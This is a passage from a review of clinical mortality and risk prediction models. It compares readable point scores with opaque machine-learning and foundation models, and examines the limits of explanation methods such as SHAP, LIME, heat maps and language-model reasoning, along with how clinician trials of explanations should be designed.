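With the same nine variables, the opaque model was only 0.005 ahead of the readable score. Most of the larger forest's lead over that score came from its 15 additional variables, though adding them did not improve logistic regression.

The logistic regression assumed that risk rises or falls steadily with each measurement, so it could not represent that low and high temperatures are both dangerous. AutoScore can represent this, since it gives 12 points below 36°C, none between 36.5°C and 37.5°C, and 9 at 38°C or above. A random forest can too, and it can learn that two abnormal readings together are more dangerous than their separate effects suggest.

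The difference between 0.780 and 0.809 could matter to a hospital. Suppose the hospital sets each model's threshold so that the model falsely flags about 5% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients with the 8.8% death rate in Xie and colleagues' study, the nine-variable score would flag 25 of the 88 who die and raise 41 false alarms. The larger forest would flag 30 and raise 45 false alarms. The confidence intervals for these detection rates overlap, so the true difference could be smaller. The forests were also the worst calibrated models in the study, while AutoScore's predictions matched observed death rates well.

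Knight and colleagues found a similarly small gap with far more patients. Their 4C Mortality Score uses eight variables to give each patient 0 to 21 points. They developed it on 35,463 people in hospital with COVID-19 and tested it on 22,361 later patients. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.779 for XGBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees that could use many more variables.

The 4C point score had a Brier score of 0.171, compared with 0.197 for XGBoost. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. XGBoost's result was not much better than the 0.21 that comes from giving every patient the average risk of 30%. However, the researchers had trained XGBoost to minimise classification errors, so recalibrating it would probably have narrowed the gap. They compared the 4C score's net benefit with that of two older scores but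 not with XGBoost's, so we can't tell whether XGBoost's small lead in ranking patients by risk would have improved any decisions.

### A readable model with an AUROC of 0.98

Information from late in a hospital stay can make any model look accurate. *Rule-Based Models for Risk Estimation and Analysis of In-hospital Mortality* (Haas, Maier and Rothgang, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.98 from a set of 1,217 rules, much higher than any of the intensive-care scores above. The study used 524,520 hospital cases from MIMIC-IV.

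Each rule is a single item in the record, such as a diagnosis or drug, with its odds ratio. The odds ratio is the odds of death among patients with the item divided by the odds among patients without it. The model averages the odds ratios of all the items in a patient's record and predicts high risk if the average is above a cut-off.

Some of the strongest rules identify patients whom doctors already expected to die. These rules use a form of morphine given in palliative care, with an odds ratio of 856, and two codes for brain death. The model can use any item recorded during the stay, so its AUROC of 0.98 does not measure how well it gives early warning. When the researchers limited it to sex, ethnicity, insurance, language and marital status, all available at admission, its AUROC fell to 0.69.

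Even a model scoring 0.98 would raise many false alarms. Only 1.8% of patients died, and at the cut-off Haas and colleagues chose, the model flagged 95% of the patients who died and 7% of those who survived. About four in five flagged patients would therefore survive.

Averaging odds ratios also means that adding a risk factor can lower a patient's score, which makes no clinical sense even though a doctor can follow the calculation. In Haas and colleagues' example, a patient's nine items have an average odds ratio of 5.33, just above the cut-off of 5.31. If the patient then receives a drug with an odds ratio of 4, which is associated with a much higher risk of death, the average falls to 5.20 and the model reclassifies the patient as low risk.

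Haas and colleagues deliberately left out rules that combine several items, so their results are not evidence that pattern cohorts, which depend on such combinations, predict well.

### What groups lose that point scores keep

Accurate point scores do not show that a list of patient groups would predict equally well. In a point score, each variable changes the total separately, so AutoScore's nine variables can produce totals from 0 to 162, whereas a list of groups assigns the same death rate to everyone in a group.

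Both methods cut measurements into bands, which discards information. AutoScore gives 9 points for a blood urea nitrogen of either 13 or 34, but 19 points for one of 36. The loss is greater with fewer bands. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in both survivors and patients who die, with an average one standard deviation higher in those who die. Its AUROC is 0.76 uncut, but with well-placed cut-offs falls to about 0.75 with five bands, 0.73 with three and 0.69 with two.

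Dividing variables into a few wide bands can also help, because a model with very fine bands may fit chance variation. Zhu and colleagues divided each variable into different numbers of bands, from 4 to 100. On patients held back from training, the average AUROC was 0.840 with five bands, 0.835 with four and 0.828 with 100. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that a point score with five or ten bands loses very little accuracy.

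#### The diabetes comparison

Putting each patient into one of a few groups can lose much more accuracy. In 2018, a Swedish team led by Emma Ahlqvist divided people with newly diagnosed diabetes into five groups. One group had antibodies typical of autoimmune diabetes. K-means clustering produced the other four from measurements such as age, body mass index, long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) and estimates of insulin production and resistance. The team suggested that the groups might help doctors choose treatments.

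Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) tested that idea with data from two drug trials in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*. In the first trial, they found similar groups and developed two ways to choose among three drugs. One used the average response in the patient's group. The other predicted each patient's response from sex, age at diagnosis, body mass index and HbA1c, without dividing the last three into bands.

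The second trial assigned drugs at random, so some patients happened to receive a drug that a given method rated as best or nearly best. The researchers compared these patients' blood sugar over three years with that of the other patients. The benefit was 1.8 mmol/mol for the group method and 3.9 mmol/mol for the individual method, even though the group method used extra information about insulin.

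Dennis and colleagues found a larger difference for kidney disease, but it is less informative. The groups had a concordance of 0.58, compared with 0.90 for kidney function alone, measured at the start of the trial. Concordance is similar to AUROC but takes account of when events happen. The groups did not use kidney function, and the outcome was a fall in kidney function below a fixed level, so patients who started near that level were more likely to cross it.

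Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features*, removed this problem by using the same nine measurements on both sides. They studied 114,231 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes in Sweden's national register:

| Model | Concordance, death | Concordance, heart attack, stroke and related events |
|---|---|---|
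| Two groups | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Four groups | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Seven groups | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Nine measurements, steady effects | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Nine measurements, curved effects | 0.78 | 0.78 |

One of the four groups had an average age of 71.5, with a standard deviation of nine years, so a 63-year-old and an 80-year-old could both belong to it and receive the same predicted risk of death. Adding more groups barely helped, perhaps because K-means gives all nine measurements equal weight, whether or not they affect survival.

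Lugner and colleagues also found no natural number of groups in the data. They generated artificial patients from a single population with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, then ran K-means on them. As they added groups, the fit improved just as smoothly as it had for the real patients.

#### Replies from the team behind the groups

Ahlqvist, Tuomi and Groop (2019), in *Clusters provide a better holistic view of type 2 diabetes*, objected that Dennis and colleagues' trials had excluded many of the sickest patients. The trials' entry rules would have removed 90% of one severe group and half of another from the original Swedish study. Ahlqvist and colleagues also argued that the groups differ genetically and, unlike a prediction formula, give insight into the causes of diabetes.

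In a reply published with the letter, Dennis and colleagues agreed that groups might help explain complications, but they still preferred to use measurements available in any clinic when treating individual patients. They noted that clinics rarely measure the insulin levels needed to assign patients to the groups. Lugner and colleagues' later study largely answers the objection about excluded patients, because the register it used covers almost everyone with diabetes in Sweden. But the register lacked the insulin measurements, so the study did not test the original groups exactly. *Etiologies underlying subtypes of long-standing type 2 diabetes* also found four of the original groups, but concluded that their overlap limits their use in managing individual patients.

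Both sides have a reasonable case because they want the groups for different purposes. A hospital that needs a risk estimate should side with Dennis and colleagues, at least about groups like these.

Pattern cohorts might lose less accuracy than K-means clusters because a patient can match several cohorts, and because many search methods use outcomes to choose patterns, while K-means ignores outcomes. But the evidence is not especially encouraging. Wu and colleagues' 62 sepsis rules ranked patients slightly less well than SAPS II, and Cai and colleagues did not test predictions from CohortNet's groups alone.

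### Newer opaque models and other kinds of data

Random forests and XGBoost are no longer the strongest opaque competitors to readable models. The strongest now include foundation models, which developers train on large and varied data before they are applied to a particular task. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) lists 45 foundation models for data in rows and columns, the format of most laboratory results and diagnoses.

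TabPFN is one of the best known of these models. A hospital gives it a table of earlier patients with known outcomes and a new patient's measurements, and it predicts the new patient's outcome from the table without further training. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues report that its second version beat all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. TabICL, a competing model, matched that version's accuracy and can handle 500,000 rows, and TabPFN 3 can handle a million.

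These results suggest that comparisons with random forests may understate what opaque models can now do. TabICL or TabPFN 3 could easily handle Zhu and colleagues' 30,238 training patients, so another team could run either model on the same variables and test it on eICU. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues' framework ranks foundation models against one another on six properties, including interpretability and fairness, but it does not show whether a point score would be as accurate as those models.

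Tables of a few dozen measurements are also the easiest case for readable models, because each column already means something to a doctor. Other kinds of data are harder:

| Data | What a point score or pattern needs first | Where an opaque model is likely to keep an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Long health records | Summaries such as "two admissions in the past year" | The order and timing of thousands of events |
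| Waveforms, such as heart tracings | Measurements such as heart rate or the length of an interval | Shapes that no standard measurement captures |
| Images | A description of what is visible | Details that the description leaves out |
| Clinical notes | A list of findings mentioned in the text | Context, such as doubt about a diagnosis |

Zhu and colleagues' card keeps only the extremes from a day of ordinary readings, so it loses information about trends even within that day. They acknowledge that their data do not fully capture changes over time. A foundation model trained on sequences of medical events could learn from both the timing and the order of readings. This is a reason to expect it to be more accurate than the card, but it does not show by how much.

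People sometimes translate data into readable features themselves. Wang and Rudin's mammography list used descriptions of each mass, such as an irregular shape or a spiky margin, instead of the image. An opaque model could produce such descriptions and pass them to a readable model. A doctor could then check the readable model's calculation and compare the description with the image, but could not follow how the opaque model produced the description.

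### Many equally good models

A prediction problem often has many different models that are almost equally accurate. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set. One reason they exist is that medical measurements overlap. For example, failing kidneys raise both urea nitrogen and creatinine, so a model can often replace one with the other and lose little accuracy. Another reason is that survival depends partly on chance, which no model can predict, so a more complicated model may be only slightly more accurate than a simple one.

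There are about 1.6 trillion ways to choose 15 of Zhu and colleagues' 49 variables, even before anyone sets cut-offs or points. If one choice in a million were nearly as accurate as the best, there would still be about 1.6 million good choices.

GroupFasterRisk searches systematically for several scorecards with similar accuracy. After finding one accurate model, it removes a condition, tries replacements and keeps any new model whose loss is within a margin set by the user. A hospital can then choose a scorecard that uses tests it already performs, or reject one whose points contradict medical knowledge.

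The argument for readable models is that a large set of accurate models probably includes a simple one. That is a reason to look for a readable model before accepting an opaque one, but the search may fail, because all the accurate models for a particular problem might depend on complicated combinations of measurements or on details in an image. GroupFasterRisk's pool also consists entirely of point scores, so it can show that many point scores are about as good as the best one, but testing whether any of them matches the best opaque model requires a direct comparison.

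Models with equal overall accuracy can still give the same patient different risk estimates. One card might estimate 8% and another 14%, on opposite sides of a 10% threshold. Before choosing between equally accurate cards, a hospital should therefore check which patients would get different decisions and have clinicians review some of those patients' records.

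## Where explanations added to an opaque score fall short

A hospital may still choose an opaque model because it predicts better or because nobody has built a readable one for the task. Doctors will want reasons for its scores, and developers often use post-hoc methods such as SHAP or LIME to provide them.

### How SHAP and LIME produce an explanation

SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payout among the players in a cooperative game. Here the players are the patient's measurements, and the payout is the difference between the patient's risk and a reference risk. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the share of measurement j as:

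φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

There are d measurements, and S is any set of them that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the measurements in S keep this patient's values and the others vary. The second bracket is therefore the amount j adds to S. The first bracket weights the sets so that every order of adding the measurements counts equally.

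Suppose two models both predict a 50% risk of death for a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, and 10% for a reference patient with neither sign. They differ only for patients with one sign:

| | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 10% | 10% |
| High lactate only | 10% | 30% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% | 30% |
| Both signs | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP value for lactate | ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 = 20 points | ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points |
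| SHAP value for blood pressure | 20 points | 20 points |

A doctor would see the same two bars for both models. A rule would show the difference. In model one, the risk is 50% if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, and 10% otherwise. If the patient's blood pressure recovers but lactate stays high, the predicted risk falls to 10% in model one but only to 30% in model two.

SHAP software normally compares the patient with the average of many patients. If a fifth of patients had each sign, independently of the other, the bars would be 19.2 points each in model one and 16 each in model two. The lengths now differ, but a doctor still could not tell from them whether one sign alone is dangerous. Some SHAP software can report interactions between pairs of measurements, which would distinguish the two models, but the standard bar chart omits them.

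LIME makes altered copies of the patient, obtains the opaque model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, describe it as choosing the simple model g that minimises:

Σ closeness(x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))² + penalty for complexity

Here f is the opaque model, x′ is an altered copy, and closeness gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights become the bars.

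Suppose LIME tests all four combinations in model one and weights them equally. The best-fitting sum starts at 0% and adds 20 points for each sign. It gives the patient a risk of 40% instead of 50% and is also wrong by ten points for each of the other three combinations. If LIME gives almost no weight to the copy with neither sign, because it resembles the patient least, the bars double to 40 points each. The sum then fits the other three combinations but gives a patient with neither sign a risk of −30%. Somebody has to choose how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the patient, and a doctor looking at the bars cannot see that choice.

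### What a bar does not reveal

SHAP's bars are misleading when a doctor uses them to predict how a change in the patient would affect the score. If predicted risk rises steadily with age, a patient of average age gets an age bar of zero, although the model would give that patient a higher risk at 80. A patient at 35°C can get a positive bar for temperature, even though warming the patient would lower the score.

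In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues measured how often such inferences go wrong. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. For each case, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the model's output changed. They then checked whether a reader could tell from the bars if the output would rise or fall, and if it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did little better than random guessing. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the model's output at the patient's own values) sometimes did better on simple tabular data.

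A doctor who only wants to know which readings set a patient apart from the average can still learn something from SHAP. But doctors can easily mistake a long blood pressure bar in a SHAP chart for a reason to treat blood pressure. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly infer causality from these explanations, which rest on correlations.

An added explanation can also be a set of rules. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) uses 207 rules that a program extracted from 30 neural networks for predicting arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Developers judge such rules partly by fidelity, the share of patients for whom the rules and the original model give the same prediction. A patient can match many rules at once, so the researchers designed a weighting to pick out the most relevant measurements.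 They then altered patients' data to see which measurements changed the prediction. A simple count of how often each measurement appeared in the matching rules reflected those effects more faithfully than their weighting did. A hospital needs to check the fidelity of rules extracted from an opaque model, and check any summary of them, even though the rules may look like pattern cohorts.

Imaging tools usually add a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most affected the score. The map can show a radiologist where to look without showing what the model detected there. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes problems with heat maps, including instability and limited fidelity to the model, that also affect bar charts.

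### Measurements that rise and fall together

Suppose urea nitrogen and creatinine, which both rise when the kidneys fail, always move together, and a model uses only urea nitrogen. It gives a patient a risk of 30%, compared with an average of 10%. There are two common ways to calculate SHAP values for this patient:

| Version of SHAP | How it treats the measurements outside S | Urea nitrogen | Creatinine |
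|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Draws them from all patients, whatever this patient's other values | 20 points | 0 |
| Conditional | Draws them from patients who match the values in S | 10 points | 10 points |

The interventional version of SHAP correctly shows that the model ignores creatinine, but it tests the model on patients who could not exist, whose kidneys are failing by one test and healthy by the other. The conditional version uses only realistic patients but gives creatinine half the credit, even though the model never uses it. Günther and colleagues analyse the interventional version, while Rai and colleagues' formula is for the conditional one. A chart labelled "SHAP" therefore needs a note saying which version produced it.

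Correlation also makes feature rankings unstable when developers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If urea nitrogen and creatinine carry much the same information, one good model will rely more on urea nitrogen and another on creatinine. A faithful ranking must put a different one first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking cannot leave the two features tied.

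Gradient boosting can assign very different importance to two correlated features, because it builds trees one after another and the feature it happens to pick first gets most of the importance. Under idealised assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that this feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 2.8 times. They found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

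Despite this result, SHAP can still describe each model accurately. The error lies in treating a feature's rank in one model as a fact about the disease. Readable models have the same problem, since retraining a point score could also replace urea nitrogen with creatinine. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. But the averages describe the group of models, so a hospital that uses only one of them would be showing doctors an explanation of the whole group rather than of the model it uses.

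### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on criminal-justice, credit, news and image data, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, their order of importance and the direction of their effect. In a further study, 86% of responses showed that participants either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary preference, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

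Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, looked for disagreement in hospital data. One of their tasks was to predict, from records at a Brisbane hospital, whether an adult patient would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. These were the top five features:

| Rank | SHAP, on boosted trees | Weights of a logistic regression | Deep Taylor decomposition, on a neural network |
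|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of systolic readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of respiratory-rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |

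SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs, each ranked five features. The two lists share only two features, and only one has the same rank in both. However, each method explained a different model, and equally accurate models can rely on different measurements, so some of the disagreement may come from the models. Running both methods on the same neural network would show whether the methods themselves disagree.

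Agreement between explanation methods varies widely across other clinical models. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME both ranked the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age as the top three features.

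Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they describe the model faithfully. In model one, SHAP and LIME can both give lactate and blood pressure 20 points each, and neither set of bars shows that the model requires both signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more closely. Doctors would then see fewer confusing displays, but the methods could still agree on an incomplete explanation.

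Two runs of the same method can also produce materially different explanations of identical data. This can happen with LIME because it chooses its altered copies at random. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, the problem is serious enough to limit LIME's use in high-stakes care.

Changing the mix of training patients also changes the explanations. Rai and colleagues predicted lung cancer from British general-practice records, using training samples of 13,460 people. Half the people in one sample had cancer, while only 0.6% did in another, as in the full records. For one patient with cancer, LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 with the first model and 0.01 with the second. But the second model had only 82 cancer cases to learn from, compared with 6,730 for the first. Much of the difference in weights therefore probably comes from a change in the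 model, which a faithful explanation should reflect.

#### How intensive-care staff responded to conflicting explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each participant saw two cases, with the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. In one case, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. In the other, both methods included the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

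The participants were not very concerned about the disagreement, as long as the alert was accurate. They treated an alert as a prompt to examine the patient, and three pointed out that different evidence can support the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three said ambiguous factors could confuse them, and 12 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own reasoning.

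These findings offer limited reassurance because every prediction in the exercise was correct. A doctor at the bedside does not know whether an alert is correct, and reasons matter most when it might be wrong. Clinicians who prefer the explanation that fits their own view may also choose the one that describes the model less accurately. If the second method described the model accurately, the model was relying on something other than the vital sign that triggered the alert, and a doctor who dismissed that explanation would have missed a useful warning.

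### Making a biased model look harmless

LIME and interventional SHAP test a model largely on artificial patients, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Suppose a model bases its scores on insurance status. The developer adds a check for unlikely combinations of measurements, such as very high creatinine with normal urea nitrogen, and has the model score those patients by age instead. Real patients still get scores based on insurance, but the bar chart explaining their scores shows age as the main reason.

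Krishna and colleagues cite attacks on LIME and SHAP demonstrated by Slack and colleagues. Günther and colleagues proved that interventional SHAP is inherently vulnerable to such manipulation when two measurements always match in real patients. A developer can then change the SHAP values by changing the model's predictions for mismatched combinations, without changing its predictions for a sample of real patients.

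A hospital therefore should not accept a supplier's bar charts as evidence that a model is fair. Comparing missed deaths and false alarms between groups of real patients is a better test, because it uses the scores those patients receive.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to honest developers who use any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the bars add up to the difference from the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each bar depends only on that feature's curve. SHAP and integrated gradients (a common method for neural networks) meet both conditions.

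Suppose a doctor uses the lactate bar to judge whether the model's risk rises or falls as lactate increases. The theorem states that, in the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% each. The proof constructs two models with identical lactate bars, but near the patient's lactate level, risk rises with lactate in one model and falls in the other. SHAP compares the patient with a reference population, so changes to the predictions for very different patients can cancel out this local difference. The theorem requires a flexible type of model, such as a neural network of reasonable size. It does not show that SHAP misleads for every such model, but the poor results in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest the problem goes beyond specially constructed examples.

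Günther and colleagues asked whether users can learn anything from an explanation about the model's predictions for other patients, beyond what they learn from the score. They proved that users cannot do so from a SHAP explanation if the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. For any SHAP values and any set of predictions for a finite sample of other patients, some tree produces both. SHAP explanations do become informative when the tree's depth has a known limit. The researchers found the same pattern for several other methods, and therefore conjectured that a model has useful explanations for all patients only if it is already simple.

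This definition of "informative" is demanding. The negative result covers even models that add up a separate curve for each measurement, where SHAP gives each curve's contribution exactly. A bar chart of these contributions accurately describes one patient's score, but a doctor cannot safely apply it to the next patient. Real tree ensembles also have limited depth, although hundreds of shallow trees can add up to a very complicated model, and a bar chart does not normally show the depth limit.

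Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then querying the model directly. To see how the score depends on lactate, a developer can enter 20 lactate values for the same patient and plot the resulting scores. Repeating this with normal blood pressure would immediately distinguish model one from model two. Correlated measurements still require care, because some combinations of values may never occur in real patients.

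### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can turn a bar chart into readable prose, or make a prediction themselves and give reasons for it. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. A random forest predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and LIME explains the prediction. A language model that can look up passages in a medical reference work then rewrites the explanation for clinicians. Any mistake in the LIME explanation can carry over into the prose, where it may be harder to notice.

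The language model also makes its own prediction from the patient's data and writes an explanation. The system shows this explanation only if the prediction matches the random forest's, which happened for 82% of test patients. This filter removes some obvious conflicts, but the two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. For example, the language model might cite glucose when the forest relied mainly on age. For the other 18%, doctors don't see this explanation, even though the disagreement might have been a useful sign of uncertainty.

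Many newer language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The steps often improve accuracy, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which they did not always represent the process behind the output. Users may not see the original steps, because some products show a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing" instead.

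Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. They ran no experiment of their own, and evidence that written reasons are sometimes unfaithful does not show that they are useless. A doctor can check a statement such as "lactate has doubled since this morning" against the chart and may learn something from it, but the chart can't show whether the doubling affected the score. To test that, a developer could change the lactate values in a copy of the record and see whether the prediction changes along with the stated reason.

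### Replacing the opaque model or validating it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a doctor cannot tell whether it is wrong for the current patient. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and adds that a single error may be too many in a high-stakes decision. It casts doubt on whether such decisions ever require an opaque model and says that most developers do not even try to build a readable one.

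The two lactate models show that a summary of one prediction can be numerically correct and still omit what the doctor needs. Defenders of added explanations can argue that a doctor needs a good summary, not a copy of the whole model, but SHAP's exact total doesn't guarantee that the summary is good.

The claim about accuracy is easier to dispute. Readable scores come close to opaque models on tables of intensive-care measurements, but there is much less reason to expect this for images or long records. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as a leading opponent of mandatory explanations, objects that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. They report Rudin's reply that many opaque models appear more accurate because they overfit benchmark data. A hospital can test that claim by comparing the models on patients from elsewhere.

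People want explanations for reasons such as trust, transparency and protection against bias. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve these aims for individual patients, because the explanations themselves can fail. Thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital that developed the model, tests its performance more directly, so they advise against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

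Critics of this approach doubt that validation results will carry over to new settings. Blackman and Veerapen quote the case of a model that beat expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training but could not grade many images in a poorly lit Thai hospital. They respond that disclosing a model's training data and development would reveal such limits better than explaining each output. Their response is convincing for poor lighting, because a local trial would quickly expose that problem.

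The argument for relying on validation is less convincing for pneumonia patients with asthma, because a model that rated them low risk would have passed validation at every hospital that sent such patients to intensive care. Researchers found this danger by reading a rule, although reading the rules did not reveal every problem.

Rudin agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that an added explanation is a poor reason to trust an opaque model's score for a particular patient. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the false sense of comprehension such explanations give "ersatz understanding". Rudin would replace the opaque model, while Ghassemi and colleagues would keep it if it passed demanding tests.

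A hospital can follow both Rudin's recommendation to use a readable model and Ghassemi and colleagues' recommendation to validate models externally. It has to choose between them only when an opaque model predicts clearly better on the hospital's own patients. Rudin has the stronger case for scores based on a few dozen routine measurements, because using a readable model usually loses little accuracy. If an imaging model has no readable competitor, Ghassemi and colleagues' advice is more practical.

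### Finding errors during development

Developers can use the same bar charts more safely than doctors because developers have time to investigate a suspicious result. Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations for exploring data and debugging code, where a false lead wastes some time but does not affect a patient's treatment.

*Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* describes a high-risk heart patient whom a model classified as low risk. LIME indicated that the model had given too much weight to a normal resting electrocardiogram and too little to raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A developer could test this by changing the NT-proBNP value and recalculating the score, then check whether the training data included enough patients with the same combination.

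Explanations can also reveal inputs that a model should not use. If a model meant to give early warning of death used the morphine given in palliative care, the drug would probably appear near the top of a SHAP chart. The developer could then remove it, retrain the model and measure how much its accuracy had depended on the drug.

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) reports that the clinicians involved thought explanations for individual patients could also guide treatment choices and help busy staff prioritise patients. Their opinion is a reason to run a trial, but a chart that attributes part of a patient's risk score to low oxygen saturation cannot establish that giving oxygen would reduce the patient's risk.

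## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Researchers can test whether explanations help by comparing the decisions clinicians make with and without them. Many experiments cannot clearly show whether they do, either because clinicians always see the explanation with the prediction or because nobody checks what happens when the prediction is wrong.

### What a sound test needs

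In a good test, clinicians judge some patients unaided, some with a prediction, and some with a prediction and an explanation of it. Only the difference between the last two conditions measures the effect of the explanation. Researchers also need to randomise who sees what, or in which order, because people get quicker and often better with practice.

The test must include some wrong predictions, because if all the advice is correct, any display that persuades clinicians to agree will look like an improvement. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians using a diagnostic tool were right in 62.5% of cases when its suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was incorrect.

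Overall accuracy can be misleading even when some of the tool's advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree about 50 of 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. Without an explanation, the doctor accepts half of the tool's advice. With an explanation, the doctor accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 40 of the 50 | 20 errors corrected, 5 introduced | 32 corrected, 8 introduced |
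| Tool right in 10 of the 50 | 5 errors corrected, 20 introduced | 8 corrected, 32 introduced |

With the better tool, the explanation raises the net gain from 15 correct decisions to 24, although the doctor is no better at telling good advice from bad. With the worse tool, it increases the net loss from 15 correct decisions to 24.

Researchers therefore need to report both how often clinicians accept correct advice when their own answer was wrong and how often they reject wrong advice when their own answer was right. For the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, these rates were about 10% and 86%.

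*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians accepted 77% of the model's correct advice when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it had none. But they rejected only 35% of wrong advice with a citation, compared with 92% without one. By these figures, citations improve decisions only if the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where it and the physician disagree and one of them is right. The study appears to compare different answers with and without citations, rather than the same answers shown both ways, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

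Questionnaires are still worth including, because staff may not use a tool they dislike. But a high usefulness rating reflects opinion, so researchers need to check separately whether it is associated with better decisions.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came closest to this design. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

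Participants judged two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed by these amounts, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

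| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the standard model's predictions. The heat maps added about 1.5 points, and the two intervals overlap heavily.

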